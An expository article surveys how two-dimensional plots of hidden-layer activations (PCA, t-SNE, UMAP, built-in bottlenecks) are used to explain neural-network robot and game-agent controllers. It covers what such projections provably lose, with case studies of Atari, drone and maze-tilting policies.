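# Explaining neural-network robot controllers with two-dimensional plots of their hidden layers

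## How a neural network controls a robot and how its hidden layers are plotted

Many robots that walk, fly or grasp objects are controlled by a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connection strengths are set by training rather than by a programmer. The function that turns what the robot senses into what it does next is called its policy, or controller. Between sensor input and motor output, the network passes data through stages called hidden layers. At each moment, every hidden layer holds a list of numbers called its activations. A person cannot tell what a list of 128 or 1,000 activations means by reading it.

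An activation plot is a two-dimensional picture in which each point represents one hidden layer's activations at one moment. A robot's whole run appears as a cloud of points or a path. Someone who cannot interpret the activations as numbers may still see from the plot which situations the network treats alike, and perhaps notice where those situations call for different actions.

### The control loop

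A policy works in a loop. The network turns sensor readings into a motor command, the motors move the body, and the sensors take new readings. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) trained networks to make a simulated four-legged robot called ANYmal walk. Each network receives thirty-six numbers, which give the velocity, rotation and tilt of the body, the speed and heading the operator has asked for, and the position and speed of each of twelve joints. It outputs twelve numbers, one torque per joint. The loop runs about fifty times a second.

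Write $s$ for the sensed state, $h$ for the activations of one hidden layer and $a$ for the action. Then

$$h = f(s), \qquad a = g(h),$$

where $f$ is everything the network computes before that layer and $g$ is everything it computes after. The cut can fall at any hidden layer, and moving it changes $f$, $g$ and $h$ together. Inside $f$ and $g$ the arithmetic is simple. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Training sets the weights. In most robots they then stay fixed, and only $s$ and $h$ change as the robot moves. (Some policies give a probability for each possible action and then draw one, as Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, explains; for those, $g$ gives the probabilities.)

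If two sensed states produce the same $h$, the policy must respond to both in the same way, because $h$ is the only input to $g$. However, two very different patterns of activation can also lead to the same action.

### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy carries activations from one moment to the next, so the formula gains a second input:

$$h_t = f(s_t, h_{t-1}).$$

This lets the policy use information missing from the current reading. The 36 signals of the simulated ANYmal include velocities but no accelerations, and a sideways shove shows up first as an acceleration. Rush and colleagues suggest that the recurrent layer may hold an estimate of this acceleration, but say that confirming this would take further analysis. Their layer is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common recurrent design. It has 128 cells with two numbers each, so its memory is a list of 256 numbers. Many designers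 avoid recurrence and feed the network several past readings at once.

Memory also lets the activations keep changing while the input $s$ stays constant. The terms for describing this change come from the mathematics of dynamical systems. A fixed point is a pattern of activations $h^*$ that reproduces itself, $h^* = f(s, h^*)$, so the activations stop changing once they reach it. Some fixed points are attractors, which all nearby patterns move toward. Others are saddle points, where nearby patterns move closer along some directions and away along at least one. With the sensor readings set to zero, one of Rush and colleagues' controllers had three fixed points: two attractors and a saddle point between them.

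A limit cycle is a closed loop of patterns that the activations repeat and return to after a small disturbance. Walking is a natural example because the legs repeat the same movement. *From Data-Fitting to Discovery* (2023) reports that the limit cycles in a walking controller's recurrent activations stay elliptical and stretch as the robot speeds up. These cycles depend on the legs and the ground as well as the network, so they are a property of the whole feedback loop, not of $f$ alone.

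### Where the method comes from

The first such pictures showed classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. *Coloring black boxes* (Duch, 2018), first presented at a conference in 2003, plotted a network's outputs rather than its hidden layers. One network sorted wines into three grape varieties using 13 chemical measurements. Duch assigned each variety a corner of a triangle and placed each wine according to the network's three outputs, so that confident answers lay in the corners and doubtful ones closer to the middle. Two networks made no errors on the training wines, but one did markedly worse on new wines, and its errors on those fell close to wines that were isolated in its plot. A year after the conference, *Visualization of hidden node activity in neural networks* (Duch, 2004) plotted the hidden units.

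In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (January 2017), Rauber, Fadel and colleagues plotted the hidden layers of image classifiers using a method that robot researchers would recognise today. They ran 2,000 test images through a trained network, stored one layer's activations for each image, reduced each list of activations to two numbers with t-SNE (explained below) and coloured the resulting points by the correct category. They measured how well the colours separated with the "neighbourhood hit", which is the share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the plot that have the same colour as the point, averaged over all points. The choice of layer matters a good deal, since the neighbourhood hit for one network that read photographed house numbers was 52.78% at the first hidden layer and 67% at the last.

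Their most convincing result came from the same house-number plots, in which each digit formed two clusters instead of one. Rauber and colleagues inspected the images behind the points and found that one cluster held dark digits on light backgrounds and the other held light digits on dark. They guessed that this difference made the network's task harder, and tested the guess by converting all images to outlines, which removed the difference, and training again. Accuracy rose by almost four percentage points for the simpler of their two networks and by 0.65 points for the other. Practitioners already knew that some kinds of preprocessing helped on this dataset, but nobody had given this reason for it.

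### Making an activation plot

*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) describes the procedure for networks that learn to play Atari video games by trial and error. Applied to a robot, the procedure works as follows.

1. Train the policy, then let the robot run and record rollouts. A rollout is one recorded run of the robot under its policy.
2. At every time step, store the activations of one chosen layer, along with the sensor readings, the action, the reward (the score that training tries to maximise) and the camera or simulator frame. The result is a table with one row per moment and one column per unit. Zahavy and colleagues had 120,000 rows of 512 numbers.
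3. Reduce each row to two numbers and draw it as a point.
4. Colour the points by something that the reduction did not use: the action, the reward, the time, or whether the run ended well.
5. Link each point to its frame. In Zahavy and colleagues' tool a click on a point brings up the game image, and buttons step forwards and backwards through the run.

To interpret a cluster of dots, someone has to look at what the robot was facing when it produced them. *DRLViz* (2019) presents an interface for this, which connects a navigating agent's memory to its decisions and to a playback of the episode.

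Each step involves an easily overlooked choice that affects the plot. The first is which rollouts to use, since a plot can only show situations that were recorded. For a robot that picks up an object, *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) uses three episodes, all successful. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) made the game-playing agent take a random action one time in five so that it reached states it would otherwise have missed, and they collected nearly 25,000 states. For a robot that might hurt someone, near misses and failures are presumably the most important moments to plot, and a recording of only successes leaves them out.

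The next choice is how to colour the points, and for robots the most common way is by action. A recent example is *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026), about a policy that steers a microrobot through maps of blood vessels taken from images of the retina. It plots the final hidden layer and sorts the actions into four ranges of angle, and the points group clearly by colour. This grouping is largely expected, because the final hidden layer is one step before the output, so $g$ is very simple there and nearby activations almost always produce similar actions. In *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (2018), the map of a drone policy that only flew forward or right correctly has no patches in the colour for "left", but a tally of the drone's actions would have shown the same thing.

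When a plot is coloured by reward, points with similar reward can lie close together even if the network has learned nothing. The object-picking study found this grouping in its trained network, but a network with completely random weights showed a similar level of structure when given the same compact (non-image) description of the scene. Rauber and colleagues found a similar effect with handwritten digits, where the neighbourhood hit was 83.78% before any training and 98.36% after it. Because much of the order in a plot can come from the inputs, a plot of the untrained network belongs beside the plot of the trained one. When the object-picking policy worked from camera images, the untrained network did not show the structure, which is evidence that training produced it.

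### Reducing many numbers to two

Three methods do most of the work in step 3. The oldest and simplest is principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the two directions in which the activations vary most. Take $N$ recorded activation lists $h_1, \dots, h_N$ with mean $\bar h$ and form the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_i - \bar h)(h_i - \bar h)^\top .$$

Its eigenvectors are directions at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. PCA keeps the eigenvectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ with the two largest eigenvalues $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and puts moment $i$ at

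$$y_i = \big(v_1^\top (h_i - \bar h),\; v_2^\top (h_i - \bar h)\big).$$

The plot keeps a share of the variance equal to $(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$ divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. PCA is linear, so the plot shows the cloud of activations from a single angle, the one that preserves the most variance. Once $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known, the same formula places the activations from any later moment on the same plot. Researchers who study recurrent policies tend to prefer PCA because a closed path in the full space is also closed in the plot. However, Rush and colleagues warn that their plot of the fixed points is oversimplified, because the activations leave the plotted plane as they settle.

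t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, gives up on distances and tries to keep neighbours. *FUnc-SNE* (2025) sets out the formulas in full. For each moment $i$, t-SNE turns the distances to all other moments into probabilities that fall off along a bell curve:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-\lVert h_i - h_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2N}.$$

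A large $p_{ij}$ means that $i$ and $j$ are close neighbours in the hidden layer. On the page, where the points have positions $y_i$, a similar formula with a slower fall-off defines $q_{ij}$:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

The slower fall-off lets moderately distant points sit further apart on the page, which keeps the middle of the map from filling up. The algorithm then shifts the points step by step to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly $q$ matches $p$:

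$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) describes each shift as the sum of attractive and repulsive forces between points.

The formula penalises plotting neighbours far apart much more than plotting distant moments close together. Suppose two moments are neighbours in the hidden layer, with $p = 0.01$, but are far apart on the page, with $q = 0.001$. Their term in the sum is $0.01 \times \ln 10$, about 0.023. If the values are swapped, so that two moments far apart in the hidden layer are close together on the page, the term is about $-0.002$, which adds no direct penalty. There is still an indirect penalty, because the $q$ values must add up to one and this pair takes a share that true neighbours needed. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) treats this asymmetry as part of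 the design, which keeps local neighbourhoods and tolerates distortion at larger scales.

The user sets the widths $\sigma_i$ indirectly by choosing a single number, the perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ that produces it at each point. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) defines perplexity as $2^{H_i}$, where $H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$ is the entropy of the neighbour probabilities. If a point divided its probability equally among exactly 30 others, its perplexity would be 30, so perplexity is a rough count of neighbours. The usual range is 5 to 50. *Beyond Explained Variance* (2026) gives 30 as the default and adds that there is no principled way to find the best value. The choice is harder for rollouts because a point's whole neighbourhood may consist of the instants just before and after it in the same run. At fifty time steps a second, 30 successive moments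 cover only 0.6 seconds. The resulting thread on the map may reflect little more than the passage of time.

UMAP, the third method, joins each point to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph, then searches for a two-dimensional arrangement of the points that gives a similar graph. It usually runs faster than t-SNE on large recordings, and the user again has to choose a neighbourhood size.

### Building the two dimensions into the network

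All of these methods are post-hoc projections, meaning that the reduction happens outside the network after it is finished. The alternative is to make everything the controller uses pass through a hidden layer of only two units, which can be plotted without any reduction. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) notes that plotting hidden patterns directly is useful only for layers of three units or fewer, because people are bad at reading data in four or more dimensions.

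With a built-in two-dimensional layer, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, and the plot's axes are the inputs to $g$. We can therefore calculate $g$ at every point on the plot and shade the background with the action the robot would take there, including at points that no rollout reached. A PCA or t-SNE plot doesn't allow this, because many different activation lists may share one point. The shading is guaranteed to be correct only if all the information that determines the action passes through the layer. A recurrent policy that keeps additional memory elsewhere, for example, also acts on information that the plot doesn't show.

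Bernaerts, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Sparse bottleneck neural networks for exploratory non-linear visualization of Patch-seq data*, built a network of this kind for biology. It predicts the electrical behaviour of nerve cells from the activity of their genes, passing the data through a bottleneck of two units. Zhang and colleagues trained a small extra network, together with the policy, to map their video-game agents' features onto a plane. The finished map is fixed, whereas t-SNE gives a new arrangement with each random start. But the policy still receives the full features plus the number of the cluster that the current moment falls in, so the plane isn't a bottleneck and the output of $g$ can depend on much that the map leaves out.

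The main alternative to plotting the activations is rule extraction, which derives if-then rules, a decision tree or a state machine that imitates the network. Researchers have studied it far more. In a survey of over 250 papers, Saulières counts 34 that explain a policy by fitting a readable substitute to it, half of them with decision trees, and three that visualise the network's internal space, all for networks that play Atari games.

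## What a two-dimensional plot must lose

A post-hoc projection turns a hidden layer's activations $h$ into a position $y = \phi(h)$ on the page. The robot's action, $a = g(h)$, depends on the full activations, so two moments can share a point on the plot even though the robot acts differently in them. How often this happens depends on how much of the information $g$ uses is lost in the projection, and PCA, t-SNE and UMAP all choose $\phi$ without reference to $g$.

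Suppose a hidden layer has three independent units with variances 9, 4 and 0.01, and the robot brakes whenever the third unit exceeds 0.2. A two-dimensional PCA plot shows the first two units and discards the third, the only one that braking depends on. The plot still keeps 13/13.01, or 99.92%, of the variance, which makes it nearly perfect by the usual measure. If the third unit is normally distributed around zero, its standard deviation is 0.1, so the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean. The robot then brakes in about 2.3% of states, or roughly 230 points in a recording of 10,000 moments. Because the units are independent, braking is equally likely in every region of the plot.

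Colouring the points by action would at least hint at the problem, since the braking colour would appear as isolated specks instead of a patch. But a viewer could easily take the specks for noise, or miss them where other points cover them. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 specialists, recommend plotting later components too, because points that overlap on the first two may separate on the third or fourth. That works here, but a layer of 128 units has 8,128 pairs of components, and variance is a poor guide to which pair matters. Multiplying the third unit's activation by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged, but it raises the unit's variance to 100, so PCA puts the unit on the first axis.

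t-SNE and UMAP have the same weakness because they start from distances. In the original example the average squared distance between two moments is 26.02, of which the braking unit contributes 0.02. It affects who counts as a neighbour only in recordings so dense that neighbours lie a few tenths of a unit apart.

### Why some points must merge

A continuous projection, in which small changes in $h$ produce small moves on the page, can't give every pattern of activation its own point, even if it bends the space. *Dimensionality Reduction has Quantifiable Imperfections* (Lui, Huang and colleagues, 2018) starts from a classical result in topology that no continuous map from a region to a space of fewer dimensions is one-to-one.

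The reason is easiest to see one dimension down, with a continuous map $\phi$ from a circle to a line. For each point $x$ on the circle, let $d(x) = \phi(x) - \phi(-x)$ be the difference between where $x$ and the opposite point land. Moving $x$ halfway round the circle swaps the two points, which changes the sign of $d$. Since $d$ changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere along the way, and there the two opposite points land on the same spot. The Borsuk-Ulam theorem extends this to continuous maps from a sphere to a plane, which must also send some pair of opposite points to the same place. A three-dimensional region contains spheres of many sizes, and each has such a pair. If the activations fill a ball of radius $R$, two states $2R$ apart, the greatest distance possible in the ball, share a point on the plot.

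The argument has limits. Merging two states on the plot does no harm if the robot acts alike in both. A plot can always give each state in a finite recording its own position, so the theorem concerns all the states the robot might reach, not only the recorded ones. The activations also may not fill a three-dimensional region. For example, a walking controller's limit cycles can fit on a page without crossing themselves.

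A discontinuous projection can avoid merging, but it plots some nearby states far apart. Lui and colleagues describe both faults by treating the plot as a search tool. For the hidden state at a given moment, the relevant states are those within a radius $r$ of it in the hidden layer, and the found states are those plotted close to it. Precision is the share of found states that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant states that are found. Lui and colleagues proved that no map to fewer dimensions, continuous or not, has perfect precision and recall throughout a region.

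For continuous maps they also bounded the damage. Take states that fill a ball of radius $R$ in $n$ dimensions and a map that stretches distances by at most a factor $L$. If the viewer searches a radius of $Lr$ on a two-dimensional plot, the bound for small $r$ simplifies to roughly

$$\text{precision} \le \frac{2}{n}\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^{n-2}$$

at the worst place on the plot. With $r = R/10$ this is 6.7% for three dimensions and 0.04% for five. Here $n$ counts the directions in which the activations really vary, which may be far fewer than the number of units, so the bound is much milder for a controller with simple activity.

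Two dimensions can also be too few for a finite recording. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* proves that if the points are drawn at random from a high-dimensional sphere, any plot of limited size puts nearly every point right beside one that was far away. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) show that for nearly all possible patterns of neighbours among $N$ points, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and non-neighbours apart grows at least in proportion to $\log N$. If every neighbour must be closer than every non-neighbour by a fixed margin, the number needed in ordinary flat space is roughly proportional to $N$.

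Both results describe random data, and a robot's activations are not random. Snoeck and colleagues note that paths and cycles fit easily into a few dimensions. The activations at successive moments of a rollout form a path, so a plot of one steady gait may lose very little. We have less reason to expect this for a robot that handles many objects in many rooms.

### Clusters, gaps and outliers on a t-SNE plot

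Several groups have proved that if the data form well-separated, roughly spherical clusters, a t-SNE plot will separate them too. But a viewer can't infer from separate clusters on the plot that the hidden layer has separate clusters. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that for any dataset with clusters, there is another whose clusters are as weakly separated as one likes, but which has the same set of possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity.

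The proof turns on the neighbour probabilities $p_{j|i}$. Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between moments $i$ and $j$, and add the same constant $C$ to every squared distance:

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of t-SNE's input probabilities by the same factor, $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within each of two clusters and 100 between them, so that points in different clusters are ten times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 9,900 to each squared distance makes the distances about 99.5 and 100. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE computes the same probabilities and draws the same wide gap.

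This construction needs almost as many dimensions as there are points. A layer of 128 units can hold at most 129 points at exactly equal distances, so 10,000 recorded moments cannot come arbitrarily close to the extreme case. They can move towards it, because independent noise in many units adds a similar amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues drew two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions and found that the plot hardly changed while the distances evened out. They grant that this property may filter out noise, which would make the plot easier to read if the noise has nothing to do with the robot's behaviour. But a viewer can't treat the width of a gap between "walking" and "falling" as a safety margin.

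The sizes of clusters are also unreliable. If one isolated cluster spreads out tenfold in the hidden layer, the widths $\sigma_i$ of its points grow tenfold to keep the perplexity constant, and the probabilities do not change. Distances between clusters are the least reliable, because $p_{ij}$ is close to zero for two moments in different clusters. The formula therefore contains almost no information about where one cluster should lie relative to another, and the arrangement depends heavily on the starting positions.

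A common response is to run t-SNE from several random seeds, which shows how much a plot depends on the starting position. The t-SNE plots of one game-playing agent varied measurably between seeds. But agreement between seeds cannot establish that the data are strongly separated, because the theorem covers every arrangement at which the algorithm can stop. The dataset and its weakly separated double remain indistinguishable however many seeds are used.

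Changing the seed also leaves the recording unchanged, and adding one moment to the recording can change the plot more than a new seed does. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added a single point at the average of all 400. The two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot but remained in the PCA plot. In so many dimensions, the average is the nearest neighbour of most points, so t-SNE pulls them towards it. One such point affected UMAP less, though several could still change the shape of its clusters.

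Losing outliers is probably the most serious problem for a robot, because a fall or near-collision may produce activations unlike anything else in the recording. Every moment's probabilities $p_{j|i}$ add up to one, however remote the moment is. An outlier's $\sigma_i$ widens until it has as many effective neighbours as the perplexity specifies, and t-SNE draws it in towards them. Bergam and colleagues measure this effect by dividing the gap between one point and the rest by the diameter of the rest (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They proved that in any resting arrangement this ratio is at most 3.266 plus a term that vanishes as the number of points grows, whatever the ratio was in the data.

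The theorem alone isn't very alarming, because a point three diameters away would still be hard to miss. The experimental results are alarming, because the plotted ratio seldom passed 0.2 and some outliers ended up in the middle of the other points. One sample of 5,050 financial records included 50 cases of fraud, all of them outliers by this definition. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other records, but t-SNE mixed them together.

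*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* questions the formula itself. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, with all $\sigma_i$ fixed at one value, the arrangement with the lowest possible Kullback-Leibler divergence places nearly all points in a tiny ball. Users may not see this collapse, because the algorithm normally stops at a local minimum, which may look far better. In numerical tests on points from two halves of a sphere, t-SNE separated the halves, but within each half it placed many points next to others that had not originally been close. Good-looking plots may therefore depend partly on where the algorithm stops. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* still describes the method's theoretical properties as poorly understood.

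### Placing a new state on an existing plot

Someone who has labelled the regions of a plot will want to see where the robot is on it now. PCA makes this possible because its formula applies to any $h$. Standard t-SNE only computes positions for the recorded moments, so it provides no function $\phi$ for placing a new one. Running it again with the new moment included may rearrange the whole plot and make the old labels invalid.

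*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) worked around this by freezing the existing points and letting the algorithm move only the new one. This assumes that one extra point would hardly disturb the others. In the paper's tests on datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 points, deleting a point changed the overall arrangement by 3% to 7%, and the error generally shrank as the dataset grew.

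They used this tool to follow a new point as it moved in a straight line from the centre of one cluster to the centre of another that overlapped it. Its plotted position stayed on the first cluster's side until the point was 47% of the way along, and by 48% it had jumped to the other side. This jump explains why t-SNE draws clean gaps through overlapping data. A robot whose activations lie midway between two behaviours would appear to be firmly in one of them, which would hide the ambiguity when a supervisor would most want to see it.

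Low perplexity causes a different fault, small false clusters in arbitrary places. Liu and colleagues score each point's sensitivity to tiny changes in the input and suggest raising the perplexity until the highest scores stop falling quickly. This is better than choosing the perplexity by eye, which is how a study of a simulated humanoid robot chose it.

States from outside the training conditions are even harder to plot accurately. Liu and colleagues fed an image classifier both familiar photographs and pictures of textures from an unrelated collection, then plotted one hidden layer. Some of the textures landed inside tight clusters of deer, trucks and cars. To find them, Liu and colleagues scored each plotted point by how far it moved when its input changed moderately. When a misplaced texture was compared with an ordinary photograph, the score ranked the texture as more suspicious 75%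 of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is useful for checking a finished plot, but it is too slow for a walking robot's control loop, which allows a fiftieth of a second. Computing it took 35 seconds per point in the exact version and about half a second with every shortcut.

A parametric projection solves the placement problem by training a function, usually another neural network, to map any $h$ to a position, rather than adjusting positions one by one. The old labels stay valid, and placing each new state takes one quick calculation. But the function is normally continuous, so the merging argument fully applies. It also returns a position for every input, including activations unlike any it was trained on, with no sign that the position is a guess.

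### Scoring a projection

Researchers can check a finished plot against the activations it came from. The faults to look for are false neighbours, which are close on the page but not in the hidden layer, and missing neighbours, which are close in the layer but not on the page. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) points out that most quality scores lump the two together. Trustworthiness and continuity are a pair of scores that keep them apart. For $N$ points and neighbourhoods of size $k$, *Self-motion as a structural prior for coherent and robust formation* (2025) gives trustworthiness as

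$$T = 1 - \frac{E}{M}, \qquad E = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in F_i} (r_{ij} - k), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}\,Nk\,(2N - 3k - 1).$$

$E$ is the total penalty. When $k$ is less than half of $N$, $M$ is the largest value that $E$ can reach, so $T$ lies between 0 and 1. The set $F_i$ contains the false neighbours of moment $i$, which are among its $k$ nearest on the plot but not among its $k$ nearest in the hidden layer. The rank $r_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is the closest moment to $i$ in the hidden layer, 2 if it is the second closest, and so on. A false neighbour therefore adds more to $E$ the further it is from $i$ in the hidden layer. Continuity uses the same formula with the plot and the hidden layer exchanged, so it penalises missing neighbours. The neighbourhood hit that Rauber and colleagues used compares the plot with category labels, not with the activations.

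A plot can score high and still contain serious errors. With 10,000 moments and $k = 10$, suppose that every moment has one false neighbour among its 10 nearest on the plot, which in reality is only its 5,000th closest. A tenth of all the neighbours on the plot are then badly wrong, but trustworthiness is still 0.95. More generally, according to de Bodt and colleagues, nobody usually knows the best score achievable on a given dataset, so people can use the scores to rank plots but rarely to tell whether any of them is good enough.

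The ranking of methods also depends on how fidelity is scored. *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity* (2026) argues that scores based on the $k$ nearest neighbours favour t-SNE and UMAP, because these methods optimise much the same thing. The radius that contains the $k$ neighbours also varies from point to point, and may be tiny in a dense region and large in a sparse one. When de Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets, t-SNE preserved the most near neighbours, while PCA and a method designed to preserve distances best matched the distances overall.

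None of these scores depends on the action. The PCA plot of the braking robot would have a trustworthiness close to 1, because the third unit barely changes which points are near each other.

### Projecting on the directions that affect the action

The direct remedy for the braking robot is to choose the plot's axes based on what the robot does. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds directions that separate the averages of labelled groups of points as widely as possible relative to the spread within each group. With the labels "brakes" and "doesn't brake", the averages differ only in the third unit, so LDA would select the unit that PCA discarded. Two groups yield only one such direction, so the plot's other axis can show something else, such as the direction of greatest remaining variance.

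If the plotted layer is the last hidden layer and the action is a weighted sum, $a = Wh + b$, the rows of $W$ give the only directions that can affect the action, so no labels are needed to find them. A robot with two motors has at most two such directions, and a plot along them loses nothing relevant to that action. The simulated ANYmal has twelve torques and generally needs twelve directions, so any two-dimensional plot drops ten. In earlier layers, where $g$ is not linear, the directions that matter can also change from one state to the next.

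Choosing axes according to the action can also produce false patterns. In a layer of 128 units, some direction will perfectly separate almost any 129 moments into any two groups, even groups assigned at random. A clean split is therefore evidence only if it holds on rollouts that were not used to choose the axes.

A projection built around braking will show braking well but may hide an unrelated fault in steering. This matters because De Bodt and colleagues defend two-dimensional plots mainly as a way to notice things that nobody thought to look for, which should then be tested on the full data. One of their examples is an unexpected cluster of retracted papers in a map of scientific abstracts. Building a two-dimensional layer into the controller avoids having to choose axes afterwards, but it restricts what the controller can compute.

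## Plots of trained controllers: what the studies observed

The simplest way to study a controller's hidden layers is to record their activations while the robot runs, without changing anything. Such a study can show that a pattern of activations occurs together with some situation or action, but not that the pattern causes the action. Often it also can't show whether training produced the pattern.

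### Video-game agents

Zahavy and colleagues plotted agents that play the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman from the screen image. For each possible move, an agent's network estimates the total score to come, known as the value, and the agent normally makes the move with the highest estimate. The researchers recorded the 512 numbers in the last hidden layer, reduced them to 50 with PCA, and ran t-SNE on the result. They coloured the points using code that read features of the game from each frame, such as the ball's position or the number of bricks left. These hand-made features revealed patterns that were otherwise invisible, but someone has to write new ones for each game.

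In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and let the ball bounce around above it. On the map, three clusters contained frames from while the agent was digging the tunnel, and four contained frames from afterwards. In a three-dimensional version with arrows between successive moments, every run passed from the first group of clusters to the second through a single point, where the agent completed the tunnel.

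One of the later clusters came from a fault in the game emulator, which sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take the cluster as a sign that the network represents the game's dynamics and not only its pixels. But a frame with the ball above an unfinished tunnel also looks unusual, so the pixels alone could explain the cluster.

The maps were better at exposing weaknesses. Colouring the Breakout map by time showed that the agent kept returning to states with a few bricks left, where the ball bounced in a fixed pattern and hit nothing. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to rescue divers, the value estimates varied with the oxygen level and the number of enemies, but they did not rise when the submarine had a diver on board. This is consistent with the agent never collecting more than two divers. The map gave people a reason to look for these facts, which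 a table of states and values would also have contained.

Zahavy and colleagues also turned the clusters into a simplified model of the agent, which they call a semi-aggregated Markov decision process. They describe each moment by three numbers, its two t-SNE coordinates and its value estimate, and write them as a list $x_t$. They then sort the moments into 15 to 25 clusters with centres $\mu_i$, and assign moment $t$ to

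$$c(t) = \arg\min_i \sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w} \lVert x_j - \mu_i \rVert^2 .$$

The sum runs over the moments just before and after $t$ in the same run, with $w$ between 1 and 7, so a single stray point does not count as a visit to another cluster. Each cluster becomes one state of the model, and each transition from one cluster to another becomes a "skill". Counting the transitions gives the probability of each skill, and the model leaves out skills with a probability below 0.1. The result is a flow chart of about twenty boxes. For Breakout, the chart contained most of the strategy that the researchers had found by hand.

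They tested the model against 10,000 others with random clusters, and none scored better. But random clusters are easy to beat, because successive moments lie close together on the map, so almost any grouping of neighbouring points will produce orderly transitions. Clusters made from the raw frames or from an untrained network would be a harder comparison. The model's values were also close to the network's own estimates, but this is partly to be expected, because the estimates helped define the clusters. Any gaps that t-SNE has exaggerated also affect the clusters.

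### Good, poor and broken policies

*Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* plotted policies whose faults were already known, which is one way to test whether a plot can reveal a fault. The policies controlled a simulated drone that has a camera and three actions (left, forward and right) and earns a reward for each cube it flies into. The researchers trained one policy that collected almost all the cubes, stopped training another before it had learned anything, and produced a third that only flew forward or right. They used t-SNE to arrange the camera frames on a map and colored each frame by the action the drone took. They do not say which layer of the network they used for the maps.

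Under the good policy, frames with the same colour generally clustered together and showed similar scenes. Under the poor policy the colours were scattered everywhere, which would happen even if its hidden layer were well ordered. These policies draw each action at random from the probabilities that the network outputs, and the poor policy's three probabilities were roughly equal. Colouring the points by the probability of "left" instead of the action drawn would remove this randomness, and any order in the layer might then be visible.

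For the third policy, the map was less informative than two methods that relate the network's decisions to the camera image. In the first, the researchers generated images that made each action as likely as possible. They found that the policy still responded weakly to an obstacle on the left, but its preference for "forward" overwhelmed that response. In the second, they highlighted the image regions that most affected each decision, which were the cubes for the good policy and mostly the horizon for the broken one. A point on the map doesn't identify which part of the scene mattered, so even a map with a clear gap doesn't reveal the cause of the fault.

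In *DynamicsExplorer*, He, Lee and colleagues (2020) compared successful and failed runs of a single policy. A robot arm tilts a circular maze to roll a ball through a series of gates to the centre. The network learned the task in simulation at one friction value. Because the friction of a real maze is unknown, they tested the network in simulation with 12 starting positions and 10 friction values, from zero to twice the training value. They reduced the 256 outputs of the network's LSTM layer with PCA and displayed the result as a heatmap rather than a scatter plot. The heatmap has one row per principal component and one column per time step, and is aligned with pictures of the ball and the tilt of the maze. They chose it because they considered a t-SNE map good for an overview but hard to relate to what is happening around the robot.

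The display also includes each component's effect on the action. The LSTM layer feeds a weighted sum, so the scores of the five possible actions are (leaving out a constant)

$$W h = W\bar h + \sum_j z_j\, W v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is the $j$-th principal component and $z_j$ is the position of the current activations along it. The term $z_j W v_j$ is that component's contribution to each score. This is a direct response to the problem that variance is a poor guide to importance, and in one run several components with large values turned out to contribute little to the chosen tilt. The heatmap only included the components that make up 90% of the variance, however, so it could still miss a low-variance unit like the one that made the imaginary robot brake.

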